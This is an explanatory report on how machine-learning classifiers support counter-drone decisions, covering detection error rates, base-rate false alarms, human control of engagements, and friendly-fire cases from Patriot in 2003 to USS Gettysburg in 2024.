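# Accountability and human control when machine learning supports counter-drone decisions

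## How a counter-drone decision is made and where machine learning enters

A counter-drone system combines sensors, software and weapons to detect, identify and stop drones. Armed forces use these systems, which they call C-UAS (counter-unmanned aircraft systems), to protect bases, troops and borders, and police forces use them around stadiums and other public events. Older automation follows rules written by a programmer, but many newer systems include machine learning software, which derives its rules from examples. This software can pick out a drone in sensor data, help judge whether it is a threat, and recommend or guide the response. Its use affects how flexibly a force can act, how much information its people must take in, and who controls and is accountable for the decision to fire.

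The operator is the person at the console or weapon who watches the system and acts on its outputs. The commander has authority over the engagement (the use of a weapon or jammer against a particular target) and sets limits on what operators and machines may do.

The U.S. Army's 2023 doctrine manual on countering drones, *ATP 3-01.81*, divides the work into detect, track, identify, decide, defeat, engage and exploit (recovering and studying the wreck). The Army issued a newer edition in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations*. In September 2026, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401), the Pentagon's lead body for drone defence, shortened the list to four steps for troops. *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide from drones* (Nieberg, 2026) describes these as detecting the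 drone, tracking it and identifying it as hostile or friendly, defeating it, and reporting it. Software needs a finer division, because telling a drone from a bird, ranking threats and picking a weapon are separate computations.

Small drones typically fly at 20 to 45 miles per hour, according to the task force's figures in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*. At the top of that range, a single quadcopter heading for a base covers 20 metres a second. If a radar detects it two kilometres out, the defenders have 100 seconds to complete every step after detection.

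### Detection and tracking

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the reflections to find an object's distance, direction and speed. Small drones and birds both return weak echoes, and *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) names birds as a persistent source of false detections. Radio-frequency receivers pick up the control and video signals between drone and pilot, compare their technical features with a library of known drones, and can locate both the drone and the pilot by triangulation, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401 Issues Counter-Drone Sensor Guide Emphasizing Privacy Protections* explains. This matching needs no machine learning, but it doesn't work if the drone transmits nothing, and *DroneShield-AI* (2026) notes that military drones increasingly navigate by themselves without a radio link.

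Microphones pick up motors and propellers at short range. Ordinary and infrared cameras usually come last, to confirm what another sensor has found.

The software then joins successive readings into a track, the system's running record of one moving object. Air-defence computers did this with fixed equations of motion long before machine learning, and many still do. Learned models matter more when the sensor is a camera, because a model has to find the drone in the image to start the track and find it again if the track is lost. The operator has little to do at this stage except notice when a track drops out or when the system records one drone as two tracks.

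### Classification

A track records where something is and how it moves. A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns the track, or an image of the object, to a category such as drone, bird or aircraft. Radar can help distinguish drones from birds because spinning rotor blades shift the frequency of the echo in a fast, regular pattern, called micro-Doppler, while a bird's wingbeat produces a slower and fainter one. Engineers train the classifier on examples instead of writing the dividing line into the program. They collect and label recordings, which become the training data, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels.

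In *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026) did this with sound. They recorded 71 hours of drones and 380 hours of background noise, and added public recordings. The model takes one second of audio and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

That number is a confidence score, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance only if nine in ten sounds with that score came from drones, and that depends on how common drones are near the microphone. Drones are present in about a sixth of the hours in those recordings, but in almost none over most bases on most nights. A score that was about right in the laboratory will therefore tend to be too high in the field.

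The system raises an alarm when a score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. The detection probability is the share of drones that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm probability is the share of everything else that does. *EchoHawk* (2026), on another acoustic detector, gives detection rates at false-alarm rates of 1, 5 and 10%, because few false alarms are acceptable in working systems. Reuter and colleagues also fixed the false-alarm rate first. They set the threshold so that 1% of background seconds triggered an alarm, then counted the drones it detected.

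The detector caught 92% of the seconds in which a drone was present in conditions like those it was trained in, and 82.5% on average with unfamiliar microphones and places. Distance mattered more, with detection falling from 99% within 50 metres to 52% between 100 and 150 metres and about 3% between 150 and 200 metres. A quadcopter flying at 20 metres a second covers the last 150 metres in 7.5 seconds. At the 1% false alarm setting, a detector that makes a decision every second produces about 36 false alarms an hour unless further software merges or filters them.

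### When the drone, the background or the weather is new

A model learns only from its examples, so it may perform poorly on drones unlike them. *AirGuard* (2026) tested a radar classifier for telling drones from birds, which scored above 98% on types in its training data. When trained on only two quadcopters and two kinds of bird, it scored 67% on a six-rotor drone and about 4% on a much larger electric aircraft that takes off vertically. All the radar echoes were simulated, so the size of the drop matters more than the exact figures.

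Unfamiliar or difficult backgrounds also cause errors. The acoustic detector gave false alarms on about 17% of washing-machine sounds and 16% of chainsaw sounds, both steady mechanical hums similar to a propeller's. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained seven versions of a widely used image detector for thermal cameras. Even the version that found the most drones missed 42% of them. One of the larger versions missed 12% of drones against water, 22% against sky and 68% against urban scenes. Misses rose from 38% to 65% when the drone's temperature was close to that of its surroundings, so the same camera can perform well in one hour and badly in another as the air and ground warm up.

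Changing the camera can make detection even worse. A model trained on one collection of thermal footage missed 99.9% of the drones in another, which was filmed from the air with a camera that rendered heat in false colours. Both the colours and the scene changed, so the experiment could not separate their effects. More footage does not always help either. Scenes with buildings made up 43% of the training images but were still among the hardest.

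These misses are counted per image. A camera takes many images a second, so a detector that fails on half of them may still find the drone in time. But the misses are unlikely to be random. A drone in front of a warm wall, for example, is hard to find in each image for the same reason.

Radar did better in an urban test. In *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026), the detection rate with a clear line of sight ranged from 60% for the smallest of five drone types to 97% for the easiest to detect. Overall, the model detected 87% of drones, and 81% of its drone calls were correct. The 81% applies only to the mix of drones and other objects in the test data, and real skies contain far fewer drones.

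Test scores can also overstate a model's performance if clips from one recording session are in both the training and the test data, because the model can then recognize the session's wind and traffic instead of the drone. *EchoHawk* includes a cautionary study of this leakage, and Reuter and colleagues kept each session's clips together in one set to avoid it.

All these figures come from research models. Fielded systems combine several sensors and may perform much better, but outsiders cannot easily check. The Pentagon standardised its counter-drone tests in March 2026 but did not release the guidelines, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon counter-drone task force issues guidance on testing, federal surveillance laws* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Counter-UAS* (2026), a review of a JIATF 401 handbook, says that systems that work very well on a test range often fail in the field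 because planners rarely model sensor placement, radio propagation and network delay together.

Dependence on training data can limit operational flexibility, a force's ability to change its sensors, weapons, tactics and priorities as the situation changes. If the enemy switches to a new airframe, the defenders may need to collect and label new recordings and retest the classifier before they can rely on it again.

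### Identification

Identification means deciding whether an object is friendly, neutral or hostile. This is a separate question from what kind of object it is, so a classifier can correctly label an object a quadcopter before anyone knows whose it is. The U.S. Army manual states the difficulty: "The same UAS may be flown by both friendly and enemy forces."

The Army uses two methods to identify a drone. Positive identification relies on the drone's appearance, its emissions, or a coded reply from a transponder, which many small friendly drones lack. Procedural identification relies on the airspace plan, and counts a drone as friendly if it is in the right corridor at the right height and time. Machine learning can help with the first by detecting a payload in an image, and with the second by flagging a flight path that departs from the plan. Neither method reveals the pilot's intent, because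 a quadcopter hovering over a fence may be scouting for artillery or filming the sunset.

During the 2026 World Cup, the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the no-drone zones around venues and seized more than 700 (Putman, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, 2026). A perfect classifier would have labelled every one of them "drone", but that label would not have helped the agents identify which pilots meant harm. In December 2023, people saw drones over restricted airspace at Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on and off for 17 days. The Air Force moved its F-22 fighters elsewhere before officials could establish who was flying the drones or why, as Inside Unmanned Systems recounts from the JIATF 401 handbook. The task force makes the same point about AI in general: "It does not understand intent or consequences" (quoted in Military Times,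 *Inside the Pentagon's new handbook on countering drones*, 2026).

### Why most alarms are false

Even a model that could flag hostility directly could raise mostly false alarms when hostile tracks are rare. Suppose a base's sensors produce 1,000 tracks a day, from birds, hobby drones, passing aircraft and the base's own machines, and 2 of the tracks are hostile. The model catches 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On an average day it raises 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 true alarms and 0.02 × 998 ≈ 20 false ones, so roughly 9% of its alarms are real.

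In general, if *p* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile tracks that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other tracks that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When the base rate *p* is 0.002, even a small *f* accounts for most of the sum. This effect does not appear in a test set that is half drones.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same classifier.

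| Threshold | Hostile tracks caught | Other tracks flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Hostile tracks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 10% | 100 | 2% | 1 in 50 days |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 20 | 9% | 1 in 10 days |
| Higher | 80% | 0.2% | 2 | 44% | 2 in 5 days |

Thermal-camera tests by Lenhard and colleagues showed a similar trade-off. One model missed 54% of drones, and only 3% of its detections were false. Another missed 42%, but 37% of its detections were false. The better choice depends on how harmful a missed drone is compared with a wrong shot or a tired crew. That is a commander's judgement, even where only an engineer opens the settings menu that controls the trade-off.

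The classifier is more useful than the 9% figure suggests. Without it, someone would have to look at a new track every 86 seconds, day and night, to find two hostile ones. With it, about 22 tracks a day need a close look, and each is about 43 times as likely to be hostile as a track taken at random. This reduces the operator's cognitive load, the demand that a task places on attention and working memory. That load is heavy when an operator must watch forty tracks, remember which are friendly and answer the radio. In AFCEA's *AI/ML Critical to Army Strategy to Counter Small UAS*, Colonel Marc Pelini, then of the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, listed faster decisions, fewer false alarms and less complexity as aims for machine learning, all to reduce the stress on operators.

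A second sensor helps further. If a camera check confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly passes 10% of the false ones, the share of alarms that are real rises from 9% to about 46%. This assumes the two sensors fail independently, but fog or a tall building can make both fail at once.

Relief of this kind carries a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. Experiments have measured this bias in several kinds of work. In drone defence, trusting the absence of an alert may be more dangerous than trusting the machine's advice. A thermal detector that misses two-thirds of drones against an urban background shows nothing on the screen for those it misses, and an operator who has come to rely on it may assume that no drones are present.

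### Ranking, choice of weapon and permission to fire

If several tracks look dangerous at once, the system has to rank them. A program can compute when each drone will arrive and what lies in its path using only arithmetic and a map, and a learned model may add an estimate based on how the drone flies. People should decide what the ranking is meant to protect. Army brigades draw up a prioritised protection list beforehand, using the commander's guidance. The list expresses mission intent, meaning what the commander wants achieved and protected and which risks the commander accepts in doing so. A commander who must keep a fuel depot intact, and accepts enemy cameras overhead, will want the quadcopter heading for the fuel tanks ranked first. A commander preparing a surprise move may worry more about the quadcopter that hovers and films.

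The next step is to choose the effector, meaning whatever stops the drone: a jammer, gun, missile, laser, net or interceptor drone. Jamming the control link does little against a drone that follows a stored route, and it can disrupt friendly radios on nearby frequencies. Bullets fall back to the ground and can cause harm there. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* (2025), Grigoraș and Mușat propose software that recommends an effector for each target, taking account of collateral damage and the rules of engagement. They write that operators of current systems examine each radar track by hand and activate each defence separately, which leaves openings for a swarm. Their article argues for automation but contains no measurements. It also promises interception "completely free of human error". That is impossible, because people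 choose the settings and a wrong identification can send the weapon after the wrong target. Grigoraș and Mușat would also keep the authority to identify a target in human hands.

A person or a system must then give permission to engage. Engagement limits are the settings and orders that specify in advance what a unit may engage, where, when and with what. The Army's weapon control statuses are one example. Under "weapons hold", a unit fires only in self-defence or on orders from above. Under "weapons tight", it engages only drones that it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it engages any drone that it has not positively identified as friendly. If nobody can identify the quadcopter, the unit lets it pass under "tight" but may shoot it down under "free", even though the sensor data and confidence score are the same. *The Pentagon says drones are not a 'silver bullet'* (Slayton,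 2026) reports a broader point from JIATF 401's handbook, that defenders have already made, or missed, the most important decisions by the time a drone is overhead.

Commanders can also pass the authority to engage down to smaller units. This allows a faster response, but according to the Army manual, commanders must weigh that speed against the risk of shooting down friendly drones.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the system carries it out. For example, the console displays a quadcopter, proposes using the jammer and waits for the operator to press a button. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In this case, the jammer switches on when the quadcopter comes within 500 metres, unless the operator cancels. Pelini said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a person in the decision (ASDNews, *DOD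 Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*, 2021). Grigoraș and Mușat would move operators on to the loop, and would consider full autonomy where the risk of using the effector is minimal or the threat is severe.

The two labels don't describe how much time and information the operator has. An operator with three seconds and a red symbol on a map can approve an engagement without having checked anything. An operator who can only veto an engagement, but has a minute and a clear camera picture, may have more control. The quadcopter gets 200 metres closer during every ten seconds of checking.

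### Engagement and assessment

Once the jammer is on or the gun is firing, the other sensors keep tracking the drone in case the first attempt fails. Army instructions are to keep jamming until the drone is inoperable. The next step is to assess whether the attempt worked. If the radar track disappears, the drone may have crashed or flown behind a hangar. Software can compare the sensor data and flag the more likely explanation, but someone still has to look, and bomb-disposal specialists have to make the wreck safe. The wreck may hold the first firm evidence of what the drone carried and who sent it. It can also provide a correct label for the next round of training data.

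Suppose the wreck turns out to belong to a surveyor who had strayed off course. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. In this case, it depends heavily on records. Grigoraș and Mușat call for systems to log every observation and process for later investigation. Here the log would need to show the confidence score and the threshold in force, what the operator could see and for how long, who approved the shot, and who had set the weapon control status that morning.

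Even with a full log, it may be unclear who is to blame. The operator had no time to check the recommendation before following it. The commander had set limits that looked reasonable, and the developer's training data contained no drone of the surveyor's type. Philosophers and lawyers call it a responsibility gap when a machine contributes to harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

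## Friendly aircraft shot down: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

The best-documented evidence on how people supervise automated air defence comes from three cases in which American missiles destroyed friendly aircraft. Patriot, a US Army missile system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Patriot used rule-based automation, not machine learning, and its intended targets were much larger and faster than small drones. Published accounts of the Gettysburg case describe automated command software and data links but don't mention machine learning. Like counter-drone crews, though, the operators in these cases had to decide quickly whether to act on what a machine showed them.

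### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was at about 18,000 feet, descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming directly at them. IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment sends a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but there was no answer from this track. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen instantly.

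Patriot had classified the Tornado by comparing its flight profile and lack of an IFF reply with criteria stored in the computer. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The RAF Board of Inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

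The identification friend-or-foe (IFF) check failed at both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the engagement. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

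The board listed eight contributory factors, and most of them were in place before the crew saw the track. They included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the routes that planners had given returning aircraft. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules and was not negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

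### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. There are two accounts of how it happened.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of the shootdown. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the others more believable, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how operators had confused a jet with a much faster missile.

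The other version comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that electromagnetic interference with the radar had caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. The officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The Patriot missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent target and found the F/A-18.

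The difference affects how the operators should be judged. In Central Command's version, a better check on the jet's identity could have saved it. In Hawley's, nobody had aimed at the jet, and the error was giving an order whose effect depended on a setting the officer had forgotten or never knew. Neither account includes how much time the operators had or the state of the friend-or-foe equipment.

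The accounts of discipline also differ. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight, and calls this hindsight. Both accounts can be true, since commanders may decline a board's recommendation. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, which the public summary did not describe.

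### Training, trust and passive supervision

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same skies, more than 4,000 for each hostile missile. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 sorties, but they made up two of the eleven engagements that Hawley counts. Counter-drone alarms have the same base-rate problem.

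The board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that air-defence systems shared too little data, so a battery could be "very much alone". It also criticised Patriot for operating largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only a few missiles and the skies were crowded. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

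Hawley explains why adding a person may achieve little. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles, and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley's early studies found this mode unsuitable for use against aircraft because its rules handled ambiguous cases badly. The Army initially told units not to use it, but grew confident in it after the 1991 Gulf War, then reduced its crews' training and experience.

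An Army general told Hawley's laboratory that supervising such a system was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People lose concentration when nothing happens for hours, and they lose track of the situation when the machine does the work. In the last minute they have to work out what is happening before they can judge anything. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew leaves the system fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control. Patriot training had emphasised drills over critical thinking. The British inquiry likewise found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms.

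Hawley warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness. But the British board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and trust. Hawley also accepts that a large missile attack would overwhelm people who insisted on checking every target, so too little trust can be dangerous too.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before approval can be given, so the restriction took Patriot "out of the fight", in Hawley's words. The force lost operational flexibility because its commanders could no longer rely on Patriot crews to catch the system's mistakes. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened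 training, and similar errors still occurred in tests of new software.

### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One jet was lost after its crew ejected. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. American aircraft had struck Houthi forces in Yemen hours before, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship's crew mistook the returning jets for more cruise missiles.

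The Navy published a heavily redacted report on its investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quote it at length and describe four groups of failures.

Several sensors and data links were unreliable. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours earlier that night. The ship's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks and sometimes showed out-of-date information.

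Part of the IFF problem was in the software. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems affected ships "across the board", not only cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that links its warships' sensors and weapons. According to Business Insider, early in the deployment the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the ship's ability to exchange data, so the strike group had some warning.

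Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence but had trained little with the group. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that night's strike. One official told investigators that the group had needed a joint training voyage of more than two days.

These weaknesses led to a shootdown because of command failures. Planners had not sent the air-defence briefing to every unit. The ship's watch team believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and its system listed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so only an immediate order could have prevented the second.

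Investigators blamed the ship's captain most heavily. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports, but they also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group. The Navy's public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, weak cohesion and a crew that did not speak up forcefully enough, but omits the faulty IFF and the software.

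It is hard to tell who was held accountable for the shootdown. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* disputes that this was a dismissal and describes a change of command before the investigation was released. A senior officer said that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved", but the published report conceals names and penalties. The officer told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Investigators found that an apparent lack of accountability had upset the aircrew, and gave this as one reason their accounts of the incident had reached social media.

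### Too much trust, or no way to check?

People often cite these shootdowns as examples of automation bias, and some evidence directly supports this. Patriot crews had learned to trust the system, and the Gettysburg investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology. The rival explanation is that the operators had no good way to find out that the machine was wrong.

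The Tornado case fits the rival explanation better. A sceptical crew would have had the same symbol, the same missing reply and the same poor radio link. The missing reply was not an independent check on the symbol, because the computer had already counted it as evidence of a missile. The crew could have waited, and the board thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But if the symbol had been right, the crew could have been killed while they waited. Training them to doubt the system would have helped only if they also had Mode 1 codes, a working data link or narrower criteria.

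The F/A-18 case is less clear. If Central Command's account is right, operators did look for confirmation, and got it from another battery that made the same mistake. Agreement between two similar radars running similar software is weak evidence, because the same thing can fool both. If Hawley's account is right, the officer at the command post meant to keep a human check but removed it by accident.

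Both explanations partly fit the Gettysburg case. Investigators judged the decision to fire wrong given the "totality of information" available to the captain, so he had information to check it against. At about the time of the first launch, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where others had reported a cruise missile, though the same tracks may not have been visible on the cruiser. The watch team did not know that the IFF was failing at the time. They trusted that the equipment was working, which is different from trusting a computer's judgement that a target was hostile. But a missing IFF reply can mean an enemy, a broken transponder or a broken receiver, and the ship's record of faults gave reason to suspect the receiver. Several watchstanders told investigators that the IFF had often had problems, and the investigators concluded that the captain could have understood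 and mitigated them. The published accounts leave out whether software or a person first labelled the jets as missiles, and how long the captain had to decide. Without those facts, Gettysburg is weak evidence for automation bias in the strict sense.

### More recent cases

More aircraft have been lost to friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran, but much less is publicly known about these cases. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) reports that US Central Command attributed the loss of an F-16 near Iran on 4 December to friendly fire. That loss is too recent for an inquiry to have reported. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) describes an earlier case in which Kuwaiti forces shot down an American jet. Neither report establishes what an operator saw or whether machine learning was involved.

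The Army has investigated the opposite error, in which defences miss an enemy drone. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar and other defences did not detect it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The Army reported that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, and neither assigned blame nor recommended discipline. A survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an independent investigation. The reported findings do not show whether the sensors used machine learning. Because no alarm sounded, nobody had a machine recommendation to question, and a rule requiring human approval before firing would have made no difference.

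### What carries over to small drones

Defenders against drones face similar time pressure. They may have somewhat longer than the minute the Patriot crew had if radar detects a quadcopter two kilometres out, but only seconds if a microphone detects it first. The base-rate problem also applies. The friend-or-foe problem may be worse, because many small friendly drones carry no transponder, so the lack of a signal reveals almost nothing about whether a drone is hostile.

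Crews defending against small drones have some advantages. They can often turn a camera on the target, which gives them evidence that the radar software did not produce. Jamming a friendly quadcopter by mistake may result in the loss of only the quadcopter. The Patriot cases apply more directly when crews use guns or missiles in airspace shared with helicopters or airliners.

Machine learning changes what an inquiry can examine. The British board could identify the criteria that a Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones. A learned classifier has no written rule of that kind, so investigators would need the sensor recording and the exact version of the model to rerun it and see how it responds to similar tracks. If nobody kept those records, investigators could establish that the classifier was wrong but not why.

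## A US brigade defending bases in Iraq, Syria and Jordan, 2023–2024

The 2nd Brigade of the US Army's 10th Mountain Division defended bases in Iraq and Syria against Iranian-backed militias during a nine-month deployment that ended in April 2024. Its crews sorted radar tracks by hand and often had less than a minute to decide whether to fire. Developers want machine learning to ease this work, but the brigade's published accounts don't describe crews using it to identify drones, so they show how people managed without it. Failing to act can also be deadly, as it was in January 2024, when a drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. A watch crew there had about four minutes to sound the alarm.

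### Attacks and interceptions

The fullest public account is Modern War Institute's *Understanding the Counterdrone Fight*, by two of the brigade's battalion commanders, Max Ferguson and Russell Lemler. They count more than 170 attacks with drones, rockets and missiles. Modern War Institute's *Defending Against Drones* reports that the brigade's eight bases faced more than 100 drone attacks, almost all within about four months. If the 170 attacks had been spread evenly across the bases and over those months, each base would have faced one every five or six days.

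Most of the drones were small fixed-wing propeller aircraft that crashed into their targets. Some flew below 100 feet, where terrain can hide them from radar. The drones usually came one or two at a time. Ferguson and Lemler warn that a larger war could bring as many attacks in a few days as they faced in four months.

Soldiers shot down close to 100 drones, according to Task & Purpose's *An Army brigade’s trial by fire against Iranian drones*. This rounded total can't give a success rate, partly because it doesn't show how many drones missed or crashed by themselves. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that five drones attacked three bases on the first two days, 17 and 18 October 2023. US forces stopped three, but the other two, including one that defenders had damaged, got through and injured troops. Over the whole deployment, drone attacks injured at least 30 of the brigade's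 soldiers, according to Militarnyi's *American 10th Division Downs Over 100 Shaheds in the Middle East*.

### The crew's work

Each base ran its defence from an operations centre, where a team of nine or more watched several radar systems, checked that friendly aircraft were out of the way, warned the base, reported to headquarters and organised the emergency response. The Army's FAAD C2 (forward area air defence command and control) software combines radar feeds into one picture of the air. *Surviving the Swarm*, an Army paper by Padalino and Kuczynski on the brigade's lessons, points out that not every counter-drone system connects to it.

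Early radar software required up to 14 mouse clicks to examine suspicious tracks and launch a countermeasure. At an assumed two seconds per click, 14 clicks would take 28 seconds, and responding to two drones arriving together would take nearly a minute. Better interfaces, or software such as Lattice that merges the separate screens, could remove some of this work without classifying anything.

The crew also had to choose how to stop a drone. Missiles could reach more than ten kilometres in good conditions, but they could cost over $100,000 each, about ten times as much as a drone, and the first versions were slow to get ready. Guns responded faster but worked only within about a kilometre. Lasers needed time to burn through a drone and might only singe its paint. Jammers worked best against quadcopters under a pilot's control. At a base with wireless alarms, a powerful jamming burst could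 also block the warning to take cover.

### How a track became hostile

Some radars could query an aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder. With the others, the operator worked from the object's bearing, altitude, range and speed, which the Army shortens to BARS. Only certain aircraft can fly at 30,000 feet, for example, and an object too slow to be a fixed-wing drone may be a bird or a balloon. The crew could declare an object hostile if it was flying toward the base, outside the corridors in the airspace plan, at an altitude and speed that didn't match the brigade's own drones.

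According to Padalino and Kuczynski, engagements typically ended within four minutes of detection, which left less than 60 seconds to decide. Crews typically engaged all but the smallest class of drone before a camera could show it. A person approved these shots but had little to check beyond four numbers and an airspace plan. A classifier could add evidence that BARS leaves out, such as the micro-Doppler pattern of a propeller.

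When an operator marks a track hostile, the label appears on other FAAD C2 screens on the network. This saves other crews from repeating the work, but it can also spread a mistake. According to Central Command's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, this happened between Patriot batteries.

### Who could order fire, and who set the limits

The officer and the senior sergeant in charge of each operations centre could authorise any engagement inside the base defence zone, a block of airspace around the base. Lieutenants and staff sergeants ran the process. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force had moved authority over Patriot to higher levels of command, but that would hardly have worked here, with a minute to decide and attacks at all hours. Task & Purpose reports that some commanders slept in the operations centre, but a commander who has to wake up and hear a briefing can add little in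 a minute. Commanders exercised control mostly through earlier decisions, such as the airspace plan and the criteria for calling a track hostile.

A few soldiers shot down many of the drones. Three artillery soldiers together shot down at least 28, according to Task & Purpose. A fourth soldier, Specialist Dylan Green, shot down six at a base in north-eastern Syria (Nieberg, 2024, *Soldier earns ‘Ace of Syria’ nickname after downing 6 drones*). The three artillery soldiers had received counter-drone training at their home post and in Kuwait (Strasser, 2024, *10th Mountain Division Soldiers earn ‘Ace’ status for counter-drone defense*). Results may have depended heavily on a few practised crews, though crews at some bases also had more targets.

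Commanders did not control all the limits. For several months, missiles would not launch or destroyed themselves in flight when drones had come too near the base. Software engineers had programmed this safety feature, but commanders didn't know about it. Once commanders understood the settings, they adjusted them case by case according to the risk they would accept. Modern War Institute reports that this greatly improved the rate of successful engagements, but gives no figures.

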